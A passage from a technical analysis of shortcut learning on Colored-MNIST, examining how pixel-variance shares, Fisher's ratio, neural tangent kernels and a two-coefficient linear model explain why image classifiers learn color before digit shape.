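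*Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* also mentions proportional marginal variance decomposition, an alternative that Feldman proposed in 2005 to deal with this problem. With two features, it divides the shared part in proportion to the unique parts. Color then gets 9.0 + 16.0 and the digit group gets 0.2 + 0.4. Apart from rounding, these totals equal the separate effects, 25.1% and 0.6%.

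### What the correction does to the claim

Only one method in the table ranks the digit above color, and it does so because it enters the digit first and counts most of color's effect as part of the digit's. The separate effects are the most suitable measure for comparing two rival cues, because they don't depend on how often the creator of the data set matched color to label. They strengthen Li and colleagues' claim that color dominates. Among the differences between group averages, color outweighs the digit group by 25.1% to 0.6%, a far wider margin than the published 25.43% to 16.61%.

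The published digit share of 16.61% reflects almost nothing about digits. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen warn that a measure of this kind, which takes each feature alone, can give a large value to a feature that is only correlated with whatever is responsible. Reading the share as the visual weight of the digit group would overestimate that weight by a factor of almost 30.

The correction would be easy to check without training a network. Recoloring the same images at random, so that half of each digit group is red, would bring r to zero. Equation 13 would then hold, and its four terms should be about 25.0% for color, 0.6% for the digit group, 0.6% for the interaction and 73.9% within cells.

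## What can a share of pixel variance not see?

With the correlation between color and digit removed, the digit group (0 to 4 or 5 to 9) accounts for about 0.6% of the pixel variance. Yet anyone who can read digits can tell which group an image belongs to, so the pixels contain far more information about the digit than one would guess from that share. The gap comes from how the share is calculated, as a few made-up points can show.

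### Only the averages count

Suppose a dataset has four images of two pixels each, with brightness measured from the mean so that values can be negative. Class 1 contains (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class 2 contains (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both centroids are (0, 0), which is also the overall mean, so the between-group share is 0%. But the product of the two pixel values separates the classes perfectly, since it is positive for class 1 and negative for class 2. No weighted sum of the pixels with a cutoff can do this, but a small neural network can, because it is nonlinear.

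The 0% comes from squaring the distances. *DISCO analysis* (Rizzo and Székely, 2010) divides the variation using distances between pairs of points, raised to any power up to 2. A power of 2 gives ordinary analysis of variance, where the between-group part is zero exactly when the group means are equal. With a lower power, it is zero only if the groups have identical distributions. With plain distances, a power of 1, the between-group share for the four points is 17%.

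Now suppose the four points are four digit shapes, two in each class. If we group them by shape instead of by class, each group contains one point and the share rises from 0% to 100%. The digit groups in Colored-MNIST have the same problem as the class groups in this example, since each one pools five shapes.

When ten equally common digits are pooled into two sets of five, the variance between the sets is one ninth of the variance between the digits, averaged over all 126 possible splits. If the split into 0 to 4 and 5 to 9 is typical, grouping evenly colored images by all ten digits would raise the digit share from 0.6% to about 5%. This figure is rough because the 0.6% is uncertain. Color's share would still be larger, but by a factor of about 5 instead of 40.

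Li and colleagues use two digit groups because they define a feature as having exactly as many values as there are classes. Color and digit therefore have the same number of values.

Fisher (1925) described this dependence on grouping in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, where he analyzed the number of facets in the eyes of fruit flies at nine temperatures. Differences between the temperature groups made up 12,370 of 16,202 units of variation, or 76%. Fisher noted that such a result depends on how many temperatures the experimenter uses within the same range. He therefore considered the square root of the share, called the correlation ratio, to be of "extremely limited" use as a descriptive statistic.

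### Large noisy differences and small clean ones

Second, the share doesn't measure how reliably a feature can be read from the pixels. Suppose feature P affects one pixel and feature Q affects another. Each feature divides the images into two equal groups, and the noise in each pixel follows a bell curve.

| | Feature P | Feature Q |
|---|---|---|
| Group averages | +3 and −3 | +1 and −1 |
| Standard deviation within groups | 6 | 0.2 |
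| Between-group variance | 9 | 1 |
| Within-group variance | 36 | 0.04 |
| Share of total pixel variance | 19.5% | 2.2% |
| Fisher's ratio | 0.25 | 25 |
| Errors when guessing the group from the pixel | 31% | under one in a million |

*Fisher's ratio* is the between-group variance along a direction divided by the within-group variance along it. Q's ratio is a hundred times P's, and Q is far easier to read, even though its share is a ninth of P's. The two measures would agree if we calculated the share for each pixel separately (20% for P and 96% for Q). They disagree because equation 13 adds up all the pixels before dividing, so the noise in P's pixel also lowers Q's share.

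Face recognition researchers encountered this problem in the 1990s. Belhumeur, Hespanha and Kriegman (1997), in *Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces*, compared a method based on principal components, which retain differences in lighting, with one that maximizes Fisher's ratio. The second method finds directions in which images of different people are far apart and images of the same person are close together. It had the lower error rate on both of their databases, which contained 330 and 160 images.

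A pixel can be useful even when its average is the same in both groups. Suppose one pixel averages +1 in one group and −1 in the other, with a noise variance of 1. A classifier using this pixel alone is wrong 16% of the time. A second pixel has the same average in both groups, but its noise has a correlation of 0.9 with the noise in the first. A formula in *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) gives an error rate of about 1% when the classifier uses both pixels, because it can use the second to estimate the noise in the first and subtract it. The second pixel still adds nothing to the between-group variance in equation 13.

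Color also has a high Fisher's ratio. In evenly colored MNIST, the between-group variance of color is 17.5. Along the line between the color centroids, the variance within each color is at most 2.6, half that of the strongest gray component. Color's ratio is therefore at least 6.7, so the difference between colors is large both in absolute terms and relative to the variation within each color.

Fisher's ratio may also help explain a result that the shares do not. Li and colleagues found that adding random noise to the images increased the shortcut bias. With pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would add 0.25 to the variance at each of 1,568 positions, or 392 in total. That would reduce color's share from 25% to about 4%, and the digit share by the same factor. Color's share would therefore fall even though the bias toward color rises. Along any single direction,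 however, the noise adds only 0.25, which is small compared with color's 17.5 but could easily obscure the small differences in shape that distinguish digits.

Fisher's ratio isn't always the better guide. Using it requires an estimate of the noise in every direction, and *Cross-validation based Nonlinear Shrinkage* (2016) shows that small errors in this estimate can make classification much worse when the high-variance direction separates the classes. In that case, assigning each point to the nearest centroid works much better. Fisher's ratio also depends on differences between group averages, so it is zero for the four-point example.

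It also does not protect against shortcuts. In the student report *Pattern UnRecognition*, Gaudi applied a multi-class version of Fisher's method to ten-color Colored-MNIST. A linear classifier trained on the resulting features was right on 98% of the training images but only 38.5% of test images with random colors. With principal components instead, test accuracy was 42%. Fisher's method favored color because it maximizes the separation between classes, and color separated the training classes well.

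### Rescaling the pixels

Shares of variance also depend on how the pixels are scaled. Routine preprocessing can change them as much as switching the tints from red and green to orange and lime, which would cut color's share from 25% to 6%.

Researchers often standardize each channel by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which can change the shares of variance. Suppose one channel contains the digit's shape, with a variance of 9, and another contains a faint tint, with a variance of 0.09. The tint's share is about 1% before standardization and 50% after, because both channels then have a variance of 1. In evenly colored red-and-green MNIST, standardization would leave the shares unchanged, because the two channels have the same average and spread and are therefore rescaled equally.

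Standardizing each pixel separately changes the shares in Colored-MNIST. In a simplified example, each image has two pixels, and half the images are red and half are green. The center pixel has full-brightness ink in half the images, and the edge pixel has it in a tenth. Color accounts for 33% of the variance at the center and 5% at the edge. The overall color share is 28% because the center pixel varies more. Standardizing gives both pixels equal weight and lowers the share to 19%.

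*Whitening* goes further, rescaling the data so that every direction in which they vary has a variance of 1. This reverses the order of P and Q, changing their shares from 19.5% and 2.2% to 10% and 48%. With 1,000 directions, a feature with two groups could have a share of at most 0.1%, because the difference between two centroids lies along a single line. Color's share would fall from 25% to almost zero.

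Each of these steps preserves the information in an image, since anyone who knows the scaling factors can undo it. The steps also leave the highest Fisher's ratio across all directions unchanged. In Gaudi's experiment, whitening changed the Fisher-based classifier's test accuracy from 39% to 42%, a difference within the margin of error.

Whitening can still affect what a network learns. In *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) prove that a network with a fully connected first layer and suitably random starting weights can use the training images only through the dot products between pairs of images. Whitening removes some of the information in those products. They expect the harm to be minimal when a dataset has far more images than pixels per image, as Colored-MNIST does.

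### High variance with no link to the label

Equation 13 uses the color and the digit group of each image, but it has no separate term for the label. A feature can therefore have a large share of the pixel variance without predicting the label.

Suppose we flip a coin for each image in evenly colored MNIST and, if it lands heads, add 0.4 to every pixel value in both channels. (Dividing all the values by 1.4 afterward would bring them back into the range from 0 to 1 without changing any share.) Each brightness group's mean is then 0.2 from the overall mean at all 1,568 positions, which adds 1,568 × 0.04 = 62.7 to the total variance of 70.3. Brightness now accounts for 47% of the variance, and color's share falls to 13%. A classifier that used only brightness would be right about half the time, no better than guessing.

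Under Li and colleagues' definitions, the coin-flip brightness is "noise", because knowing whether two images share it doesn't help predict whether they share a label. But their variance calculation doesn't distinguish noise from shortcuts. Color is a shortcut in their data because of its 90% match rate, which has to be established separately.

Real images also often vary a lot in ways that have little to do with the label. Belhumeur and colleagues cite a finding that lighting and viewing direction nearly always change the image of a face more than a change of person does. Some researchers had suggested discarding the three strongest principal components to remove the effects of lighting. Belhumeur and colleagues object that these components are unlikely to capture only lighting, so discarding them could also remove information about identity.

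### Networks are sensitive to scale too

The dependence on scale could be an advantage for predicting what a network learns first, because networks trained by gradient descent are also sensitive to scale. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Wadia and colleagues show that a linear model learns the larger principal components sooner. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) uses a feature's scale as one of two settings that control its *availability*, meaning how easily a network can extract it, separately from how well it predicts the label.

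Relying on averages has a similar defense. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) compares two identical image classifiers. One was trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the other on artificial images that matched those photographs only in the average of each class and the way its pixels vary together. For about the first 50 training steps, both were equally accurate on real test photographs. In a simpler experiment with a single artificial neuron, the weights first lined up with the difference between the class averages, then moved toward the direction that maximizes Fisher's ratio, and only later reflected more complex patterns.

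So a measure based on averages may describe the start of training well, as long as it uses the class averages. In Li and colleagues' data the classes are the two digit groups, so the published digit share of 16.6% measures the distance between their averages. Nearly all of that share comes from color, so a neuron that began by following the difference between the class averages would follow a direction that is about 96% color. A random background brightness would not affect that direction, however large its share of the variance.

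Later in training, the noise within clusters of images also matters. Lim and colleagues derive a formula for how much weight a fully trained linear network gives to each cluster. If the cluster averages all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, a cluster with 45% of the images gets 6.5 times the weight of a cluster with 5% when the noise variance is 1. The two weights are almost equal when the noise variance is 0.001. With little noise, the network can fit the rare images nearly as well as the common ones, so a feature that dominates the start of training need not dominate the finished classifier.

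## Why would a network learn the higher-variance feature first?

A network that learns by gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the pixel values that the weight multiplies. Color changes many pixels by large amounts, so every image causes large changes to many weights, in a direction that depends on its color. The average low digit and the average high digit look nearly the same, so the weight changes that help the network tell them apart are small. This is the best argument for the claim by Li and colleagues that networks learn high-variance features first, and we can quantify it in the simplest kind of network.

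### A model with two coefficients

A linear network's output is a weighted sum of the pixels. Suppose the label is +1 for low digits and −1 for high digits, and training reduces the average squared difference between output and label. If we ignore handwriting and the small interaction between color and digit, every image is the mean image plus or minus a color step, plus or minus a digit step. The output is then

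output = p × color + q × digit,

where color and digit are the codes of +1 and −1 from earlier. Here p and q measure reliance directly, since turning a red digit green changes the output by 2p. A classifier that always gives the correct label has p = 0 and q = 1.

Both coefficients start at zero. With clean labels and very small training steps, they change at the rates

dp/dt = A(r − p − rq)

dq/dt = B(1 − q − rp).

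The first bracket measures how much color could still help, as the average product of the color code and the remaining error. The second bracket is the same average for the digit code. A and B are the separate effects, 0.251 for color and 0.0057 for the digit group. They are squared distances because the size of a step affects the result in two ways. A larger color step changes the weights more, and the changed weights then multiply a larger difference in the next image.

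At the start, p grows at 0.251 × 0.8 = 0.201 and q grows at 0.0057, so color starts about 35 times faster. (Because B is uncertain, the true factor could be anywhere from about 20 to 100.) With r = 0.8, the equations give these values, in arbitrary units of time:

| Time | p (color) | q (digit) | Output for a green low digit (correct: +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.02 | −0.54 |
| 19 | 0.76 | 0.05 | −0.71 |
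| 200 | 0.53 | 0.34 | −0.19 |
| 285 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

Color rises quickly toward 0.8, the best value for a classifier that uses only color, and peaks at 0.76. By then it has removed most of the error that the digit could have removed, and the rest shrinks more than 120 times more slowly than in the first phase. The classifier gets every conflict image wrong until time 285, 15 times as long as color took to peak.

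The model still ends up relying only on the digit. Training stops only when both brackets are zero, and with r below 1 that happens only at p = 0 and q = 1. A and B multiply the brackets, so they affect how fast the model reaches these values but not the values themselves. If we swapped the two variances, the network would learn the digit first and end at the same p and q.

The network initially learns color faster than digit whenever rA is greater than B. For Colored-MNIST, this happens when r is above 0.023, or when the match rate is above about 51%. A large difference in variance can therefore make the network learn color faster at first, even when color hardly predicts the label.

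Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive the same kind of condition for a network with separate parts for the shortcut and the core feature. The shortcut starts faster if its strength times (2α − 1) exceeds the core feature's strength, where α is the match rate, so 2α − 1 is r. Under this condition, the loss on conflict images at first rises above the level of a coin flip while the loss on all other images falls. They also test the condition on toy data, but they compare the unsquared strengths. The boundary between the two outcomes should use the squared strengths, because the strengths in that data multiply the inputs and the learning speeds therefore depend on their squares.

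### What the published shares measure in this model

In the model, when training starts, the squared error of a linear network falls at a rate proportional to the between-group share of the label it is learning. These shares are the two published percentages. The share is B + r²A, or 16.61%, for the digit group and A + r²B, or 25.43%, for color.

So the two figures describe the starting speeds of two different networks, one learning to name the digit group and the other learning to name the color. They don't compare how fast a single network starts to learn color and digit. Substituting them for A and B in the equations would wrongly suggest that color starts only 1.2 times faster.

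### What the model leaves out

The model can learn the digit only from the difference between the average low digit and the average high digit. A real network can also learn from the larger differences between individual shapes, so it probably learns the digit much sooner than the table suggests.

The model also leaves out handwriting, which acts as noise, and the nonlinear steps that let a network combine pixels in more complicated ways. We need a more general tool to include these.

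### The neural tangent kernel

An image's gradient lists how much a network's output for that image would change if we increased each weight slightly. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a table containing the dot product of the gradients for every pair of images. Each entry measures how far a small training step on one image moves the output for the other. In a linear network, the gradient is the image itself, so the entry for a red digit and a green digit is zero, while the entry for two red digits with overlapping strokes is large.

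The network's errors form a pattern, with one number for each training image. Some patterns keep their shape during training and only shrink. These are the *eigenvectors* of the kernel, and each has an *eigenvalue*, λ, that sets how fast it shrinks. For squared error, Lim and colleagues give the fraction of the pattern that remains after time t as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate. A pattern with twice the eigenvalue shrinks by the same factor in half the time.

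The two-coefficient model has two such patterns. One has an eigenvalue of 0.255 and is almost exactly the color code. The other has an eigenvalue of 0.0020 and is the digit code minus 0.81 times the color code, which is the part of the digit that color does not predict. This second pattern has a size of about 1.8 on conflict images and 0.2 on all others, so learning it in effect means getting the conflict images right.

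The formula assumes the kernel stays fixed during training. This holds for an infinitely wide network with suitable starting weights, but the kernel of a real network changes as it learns.

Proposition 3.1 of Lim and colleagues gives the eigenvalues of a linear network when the data form clusters with round, bell-shaped noise. Each eigenvalue is the sum of two parts:

- The average noise variance in any one direction, which is the same for every pattern.
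- An amount that depends on the clusters, and that grows with the fraction of images in a cluster and with the squared length of its mean.

The network therefore learns patterns from larger clusters faster. If two clusters have means of equal length at right angles, and one contains 45% of the images and the other 5%, the second part is nine times as large for the larger cluster.

In Colored-MNIST, the natural clusters are the four combinations of color and digit group. After subtracting the mean image, the second part has the same two values as before, 0.255 and 0.0020, so the proposition adds noise to the two-coefficient model. But this noise is equal in every direction, whereas handwriting varies far more in some directions than in others. The strongest direction could account for up to 3.7% of the total variance, about 18 times the eigenvalue of the slow pattern.

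### Availability on Colored-MNIST

Lim and colleagues also turn the idea into a measurement, their version of *availability*. It measures how closely a set of labels lines up with the high-eigenvalue patterns of a partly trained network's kernel. They square the overlap between the labels and each pattern, multiply by the pattern's eigenvalue, add up the results and divide by the overall size of the kernel. The score is high when the labels match the patterns that the network learns fastest.

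For Colored-MNIST, they used a network with one hidden layer of 256 units and estimated its kernel from 500 random training images. After 1,000 updates, they compared the availability of the color labels with that of the true labels, averaging over five runs. Availability was higher for the color labels by 0.098 when they trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and by 0.083 with squared error. For Patched-MNIST, where the shortcut is a small patch in the corner of the image, the gaps were only 0.016 and 0.012.

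The true label's availability includes most of color's, because the two agreed on 95% of the images, and this keeps the gaps small. Color inflates the digit share of variance in the same way. In a linear network, availability and share of variance are nearly the same measure, because the availability of a balanced set of labels is its between-group share of variance times a factor that doesn't depend on the labels. Based on the gray MNIST statistics used earlier, a linear network on uncentered pixels would have a gap of about 0.11 to 0.13 at this match rate, and the measured gaps are only slightly smaller. Availability on Colored-MNIST therefore seems to reflect mainly pixel variance, so it adds little independent evidence that variance matters.

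Another weakness is that training has already changed the kernel by update 1,000, so a label may score well partly because the network has begun to learn it.

The patch-size experiment is more informative because it varies the size of a shortcut directly. Lim and colleagues made the patch in Patched-MNIST 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels wide and found that larger patches were more available. If the patch is at full brightness and appears in half the images, each pixel it covers adds 0.25 to the variance. The smallest patch would then account for about 0.5% of the total variance and the largest for about 19%. Every patch predicts the label equally well, and a single pixel is always enough to detect it, so the increase in availability must come from the patch's size. However, the experiment measured only availability, not how much the trained classifier relied on the patch.

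### Theorem 7 and nonlinear networks

Pixel variance determines how fast a linear network learns because its kernel consists of dot products between images. Li and colleagues try to extend this to a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Their Theorem 7 compares the top patterns of the pixel data with the top patterns of the network's kernel at the start of training.

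The theorem assumes that the images have a mean of zero and that each has length 1, so the dot product of two images, u, is a similarity between −1 and 1. Li and colleagues approximate the kernel entry for a pair as

0.239u² + 0.5u + 0.159.

The middle term is half the kernel of a linear network, so the question is how much the other two terms disturb its patterns. The theorem measures the angle between the two sets of top patterns. It bounds the sine of this angle, which is 0 if they coincide and 1 if at least one of the top data patterns is at right angles to all the top kernel patterns:

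sine ≤ 0.477 × (1 + (N − 1)ρ²) / δ.

N is the number of images, ρ is the largest absolute similarity between any two different images, and δ is the gap between the last eigenvalue in the top set and the next one. Since every image has length 1, the eigenvalues add up to N.

The problem is that ρ depends on a single pair of images. If the data contain one near-duplicate pair, such as two upright red 1s, ρ is close to 1 and the bound becomes about 0.477N/δ. A sine can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if δ is more than about 48% of the total variance. Color has about 25%, and a gap of that size gives a bound of about 1.9. The bound would fall below 1 only if no two of the 60,000 images had a similarity above about 0.72.

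The bound can also be wrong. The 0.159 in the kernel formula gives the constant pattern, in which every image gets the same answer, an eigenvalue of at least 16% of N. Color's eigenvalue is roughly half its share of the variance, or about 13% of N, so the kernel's top pattern is the constant one, which is at right angles to color. The proof shows that the constant term does not mix with color, but does not rule out its having a larger eigenvalue. For example, if images of the same color all had a similarity of 0.3 and images of different colors −0.3, the bound on the sine of the angle between the top pattern and color would be about 0.14, while the true value would be 1.

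The constant pattern makes little difference when the two classes are the same size, as they nearly are in Colored-MNIST, because it doesn't help predict the label. It can matter when one class is much larger. Lim and colleagues trained a network from scratch on a version of Waterbirds, a set of photographs of birds in front of land or water. Most of the birds in this version are land birds, and the network first learned to call every bird a land bird. Only later did it learn to use the background.

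Li and colleagues' conclusion may still be right for Colored-MNIST if we set the constant pattern aside. A typical pair of images of the same color has a similarity of about 0.25, which makes the linear term 0.125 and the squared term only 0.015, so the kernel is mostly linear apart from the constant. Their plot of an untrained network's gradients supports the claim better than the theorem does, because the main directions still largely separate red images from green ones.

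### When a head start becomes permanent

In the two-coefficient model, color's advantage is temporary. Noise can make it last. The formula by Lim and colleagues for the cluster weights of a fully trained linear network, their Proposition 3.2, shows how. When the cluster means are at right angles, the size of the weight is

πL / (s + πL²),

where π is the fraction of images in the cluster, L is the length of its mean, and s is the average noise variance in one direction. As L grows, this weight first rises and then falls. Lim and colleagues see a possible conflict with Proposition 3.1, since a longer mean speeds up learning but can end up with a smaller weight.

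The conflict mostly disappears if we look at the output. A longer mean needs less weight to have the same effect, so the cluster's contribution to the output at its own mean is the weight times L. This contribution is πL²/(s + πL²), which always rises with L and levels off at 1. With a noise variance of 1, the two clusters from before have these values:

| Length of mean | Weight, 45% cluster | Contribution, 45% cluster | Weight, 5% cluster | Contribution, 5% cluster |
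|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.83 |

The quantity πL² is the cluster's contribution to the variance, so variance does affect the finished network, but only relative to the noise. If a cluster stands out clearly from the noise, making it stand out more changes little. Lim and colleagues found a similar effect in a small ReLU network that classified four clusters of points in two dimensions. The class boundary tilted toward the larger clusters only when the points were widely scattered.

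We can add the same kind of noise to the two-coefficient model. The digit step is short, so the network needs large weights to use it, and large weights also amplify noise. If s is the noise variance in each direction as a share of the total, noise adds s(p²/A + q²/B) to the average squared error. Because A is about 44 times B, relying on the digit adds about 44 times as much of this error as relying equally on color.

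Spreading the within-cell variance evenly over all 1,568 pixel values gives s = 0.0005. Training then ends at p = 0.15 and q = 0.81 instead of 0 and 1, so the classifier still follows the digit on conflict images. But if s is above about 0.0026 (0.26% of the total variance), p ends up larger than q and the classifier follows color permanently. A real network can cancel some of the noise by using other pixels, so this threshold may not hold for one. Still, if the noise around a low-variance feature is large enough, the classifier may never follow that feature, instead of just learning it later.

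Nonlinearity is another possible reason for a lasting preference. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* describes experiments in which networks were trained on artificial data with two features, one of them scaled up to make it more available. Each network's decisions were then compared with those of the best possible classifier. With enough scaling, networks relied more on a feature that was right 85% of the time than on one that was right 90% of the time. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and small in linear ones.

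The paper also proves, under simplifying assumptions, that a linear network has no bias toward the more available feature, but that a ReLU network with one hidden layer does if both features are equally predictive. If one feature is more predictive, the direction of the bias depends partly on the squared distance between the class averages along each feature. In Colored-MNIST this would be r²A = 0.16 for color and B = 0.0057 for the digit group, which favors color. The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem, because the proof uses an approximate kernel and normally distributed features, and the bias it finds is very weak for small changes in scale, since the first eight derivatives of the difference between the features are zero.

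### Variance or simplicity?

Researchers have found in several experiments that networks tend to learn the shortcut first. Li and colleagues' network learned color rapidly at the beginning, while the digit became dominant only later. Early in training but not later, Lim and colleagues' network gave answers on Colored-MNIST test images that matched the color labels better than the true labels. Fazla and Hashemi trained a larger network on Waterbirds and tested it on the bird and the background separately. Its response to the background settled much sooner than its response to the bird. All three results fit the variance account, but none of the experiments changed a feature's variance to see whether the order changed too.

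A rival explanation is that networks tend to learn simple rules. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three kinds of network on images of simple shapes in which several cues, such as color, shape and size, predicted the label equally well. When they tested the networks on images in which the cues disagreed, all three kinds classified the images almost entirely by color. Scimeca and colleagues explain this by each cue's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest description. Far more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple one.

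Their experiment cannot rule out variance as the explanation, because the colors also changed whole channels of the image. In Colored-MNIST, too, color is both the simpler cue and the one with more variance.

An image experiment in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* comes closer to separating the two explanations. Each image contained a circle and a square, and the color of each shape indicated the label with 90% reliability. The network relied more on the circle as the circle became larger. When the circle was four times as available as the square, the bias remained even if the circle was the less reliable cue. Simplicity alone does not easily explain this bias, because reading the color of a circle is about as simple as reading the color of a square.

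The same approach would work on Colored-MNIST. Replacing red and green with the orange and lime tints described earlier would leave color just as easy to describe and just as predictive. The change would cut color's variance by three quarters and raise the digit group's by a factor of 2.25, because more of the ink would be in both channels. Under the two-coefficient model, color's head start would then fall from a factor of about 35 to about 4. If simplicity were the whole explanation, the head start should change little.

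Pixel variance can't be the whole explanation either, because a network's starting weights also matter. Lim and colleagues trained two copies of a network to distinguish cats from dogs in the same photographs, where 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. One copy started from random weights, and the other had already been trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection that includes cats and dogs. In the randomly initialized copy, the shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels both early and late in training, and the finished network depended on the shortcut. In the pretrained copy, the true labels had higher availability throughout, and the network relied more on them.

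## Does the trained classifier follow color or digit?

With clean labels, the classifier mostly follows the digit, at least in the small networks that Li et al. and Lim et al. trained. Color still causes extra mistakes. With the flipped labels of Arjovsky et al., the classifier follows color on nearly every image where color and digit disagree. Color accounts for about 25% of the pixel variance in both cases.

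### The networks behind the variance figures

Li and colleagues trained a fully connected network on their data in two ways. In full-batch training, every weight change used all the training images. In mini-batch training, each weight change used a random group of 128 images. They added a little random noise to the images, and both networks reached 100% training accuracy. On test images colored by the same rule, the full-batch network scored 97.10% and the mini-batch network 98.06%.

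A classifier that looked only at color would score 90% on this test, because color is wrong on the 10% that are conflict images. Out of 10,000 test images, about 1,000 are conflict images, and the full-batch network made 290 mistakes in total. Even if every mistake fell on a conflict image, the error rate on conflict images would be

(1 − 0.9710) / 0.10 = 29%

for the full-batch network and

(1 − 0.9806) / 0.10 = 19%

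for the mini-batch network.

With only two labels, a wrong answer on a conflict image always matches the color. So the full-batch network followed color on at most 29% of conflict images and the digit on at least 71%. For the mini-batch network, the limits are 19% and 81%. Color's influence is probably smaller than these upper limits, since some mistakes must be misreadings of untidy digits.

The classifier's perfect training accuracy doesn't show whether it follows color or digit, because a network can learn the color rule and then memorize the 6,000 or so training images that break it. Memorizing those images doesn't help with new conflict images, so test accuracy is better evidence.

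The network relies mainly on color early in training and mainly on the digit later, although the images and the variance shares stay the same.

### Batch size

Li and colleagues attribute the mini-batch network's higher score to the randomness of small batches, which they argue weakens the bias toward color. That network classified 96 more images correctly out of 10,000, but overall accuracy doesn't show whether the gain came from conflict images. Mini-batch training also updates the weights about 469 times in each pass through 60,000 images, while full-batch training updates them once, so the two networks may differ in more than randomness.

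In a second, more direct experiment, Li and colleagues varied the batch size and measured the network's error rate on conflict images alone. Smaller batches lowered this rate.

They explain the effect with a model from evolutionary game theory. Each training image is a player with two strategies. One mainly trains the part of the network that detects the digit, and the other mainly trains the part that detects color. A player's payoff is the drop in its own error, and strategies with higher payoffs spread. Players also switch strategies at random with a small probability.

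In full-batch training, each image is matched against the average of all the others. If most images start out training the color part, training the digit part brings little benefit. In small random batches, some groups will by chance consist mostly of images that train the digit part. These images reinforce each other, and training the digit part can then spread to other images. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and as the rate of random switching goes to zero, all images eventually train the color part with full batches and the digit part with mini-batches.

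The trained networks differ much less than this all-or-nothing result might suggest. The full-batch network still classified at least 71% of conflict images correctly, so it had learned a great deal about digits. The proof also assumes that separate color and digit parts already exist. It may correctly predict the direction of the effect, but it doesn't predict the size.

### Input noise

Random noise in the images, as mentioned earlier, has the opposite effect and strengthens the bias toward color.

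Li and colleagues suggest that noise makes the conflict images easier to memorize. A network that has learned the color rule already fits 90% of the training images. To fit the conflict images, which make up the other 10%, it can either learn the digits or memorize each image, and noise gives each image a unique pattern to memorize.

Noise also hides weak features before strong ones. In their Theorem 8, Li and colleagues consider a table of similarities between images with random noise added to its entries. If the noise has level σ, a pattern of strength β survives only if β is greater than σ. The squared overlap between the true pattern and its noisy version is then

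1 − σ²/β².

If β is at or below σ, the overlap shrinks toward zero as the number of images grows.

In the two-coefficient model, color had a strength of 0.255, and the part of the digit that color doesn't predict had a strength of 0.0020. With σ = 0.05, the overlap for color would be 0.96 and the digit pattern would be lost. These numbers don't apply directly to the experiment, because it added noise to pixels instead of similarities and because a real network can use the larger differences between individual digit shapes. But the theorem shows how the same noise can leave color almost unchanged and erase a weaker cue.

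### A test in which color carries no information

On a test set with a 90% match rate, a pure color rule scores only ten percentage points below a perfect classifier. Half the images in Lim and colleagues' test set are conflict images, so a pure color rule would score 50% there.

After training at a 95% match rate, the network scored about 92% with each loss function tested. It scored over 98% when trained on ordinary MNIST.

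At 92% accuracy, the network made 800 mistakes on the 10,000 test images. If all of them were on the 5,000 conflict images, it followed color on 16% of those and the digit on 84%. Without color, it would have made fewer than 200 mistakes. So color seems to have caused at least 600 mistakes, or 6% of all answers.

This could happen because the network recognizes a digit correctly but color overrides it. Or the network might never have learned some digit shapes well, because color already predicted the label for 95% of the training images and only about 3,000 conflict images were left to correct it. Separate accuracies for matching and conflict images wouldn't distinguish these explanations, but testing the trained network on the same digits in both colors would help. If it gave the right answer only in the matching color, color would be deciding the answer, whereas a network that misread the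 digit would be wrong in both colors.

The core feature in Colored-MNIST is also fairly easy to learn. Lim and colleagues trained a larger network, pretrained on ImageNet, on the Waterbirds photographs with the same 95% match rate. On conflict images, it misclassified 53% of waterbirds and 24% of land birds, both above the 16% limit for Colored-MNIST. When the background matched the bird, it misclassified 7% of waterbirds and under 1% of land birds. One likely reason for the higher error rates on conflict images than in Colored-MNIST is that telling bird species apart is harder than reading digits, although the larger number of land birds in the training data probably also contributed.

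### Flipped labels reverse the result

On the original Colored-MNIST, which has flipped labels and a test match rate of 10%, ordinary training gave about 17% test accuracy, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

A pure color rule would score 10% on this test. Color and digit disagree on 70% of the test images, made up of 67.5% where the digit is right and 2.5% where color is right. Following the digit on these images therefore tends to raise the score, and following it on all of them would add 65 points. The network scored only about 7 points above the color rule. If it always gave the shared answer when color and digit agreed, it followed the digit on about 11% of the images where they disagreed and color on about 89%.

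| Network | Labels flipped | Match rate in training | Match rate in test | Score of a pure color rule | Accuracy | Conflict images on which it followed color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, full-batch | none | 90% | 90% | 90% | 97.1% | at most 29% |
| Li and colleagues, mini-batch | none | 90% | 90% | 90% | 98.1% | at most 19% |
| Lim and colleagues | none | 95% | 50% | 50% | about 92% | at most 16% |
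| Arjovsky and colleagues | 25% | 80% and 90% | 10% | 10% | about 17% | about 89% |

The accuracies in the table come from different tests, so only the last column allows a direct comparison of the networks. If the clean-label networks kept the same error rates on matching and conflict images, then on a test with reversed colors (a 10% match rate), the full-batch network of Li and colleagues would score at least 74% and the mini-batch network at least 83%.

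### Why the labels matter so much

The two-coefficient model shows why flipping labels has this effect. Its coefficients, p for color and q for the digit, stop changing when

p + rq = correlation of color with the label

q + rp = correlation of digit with the label.

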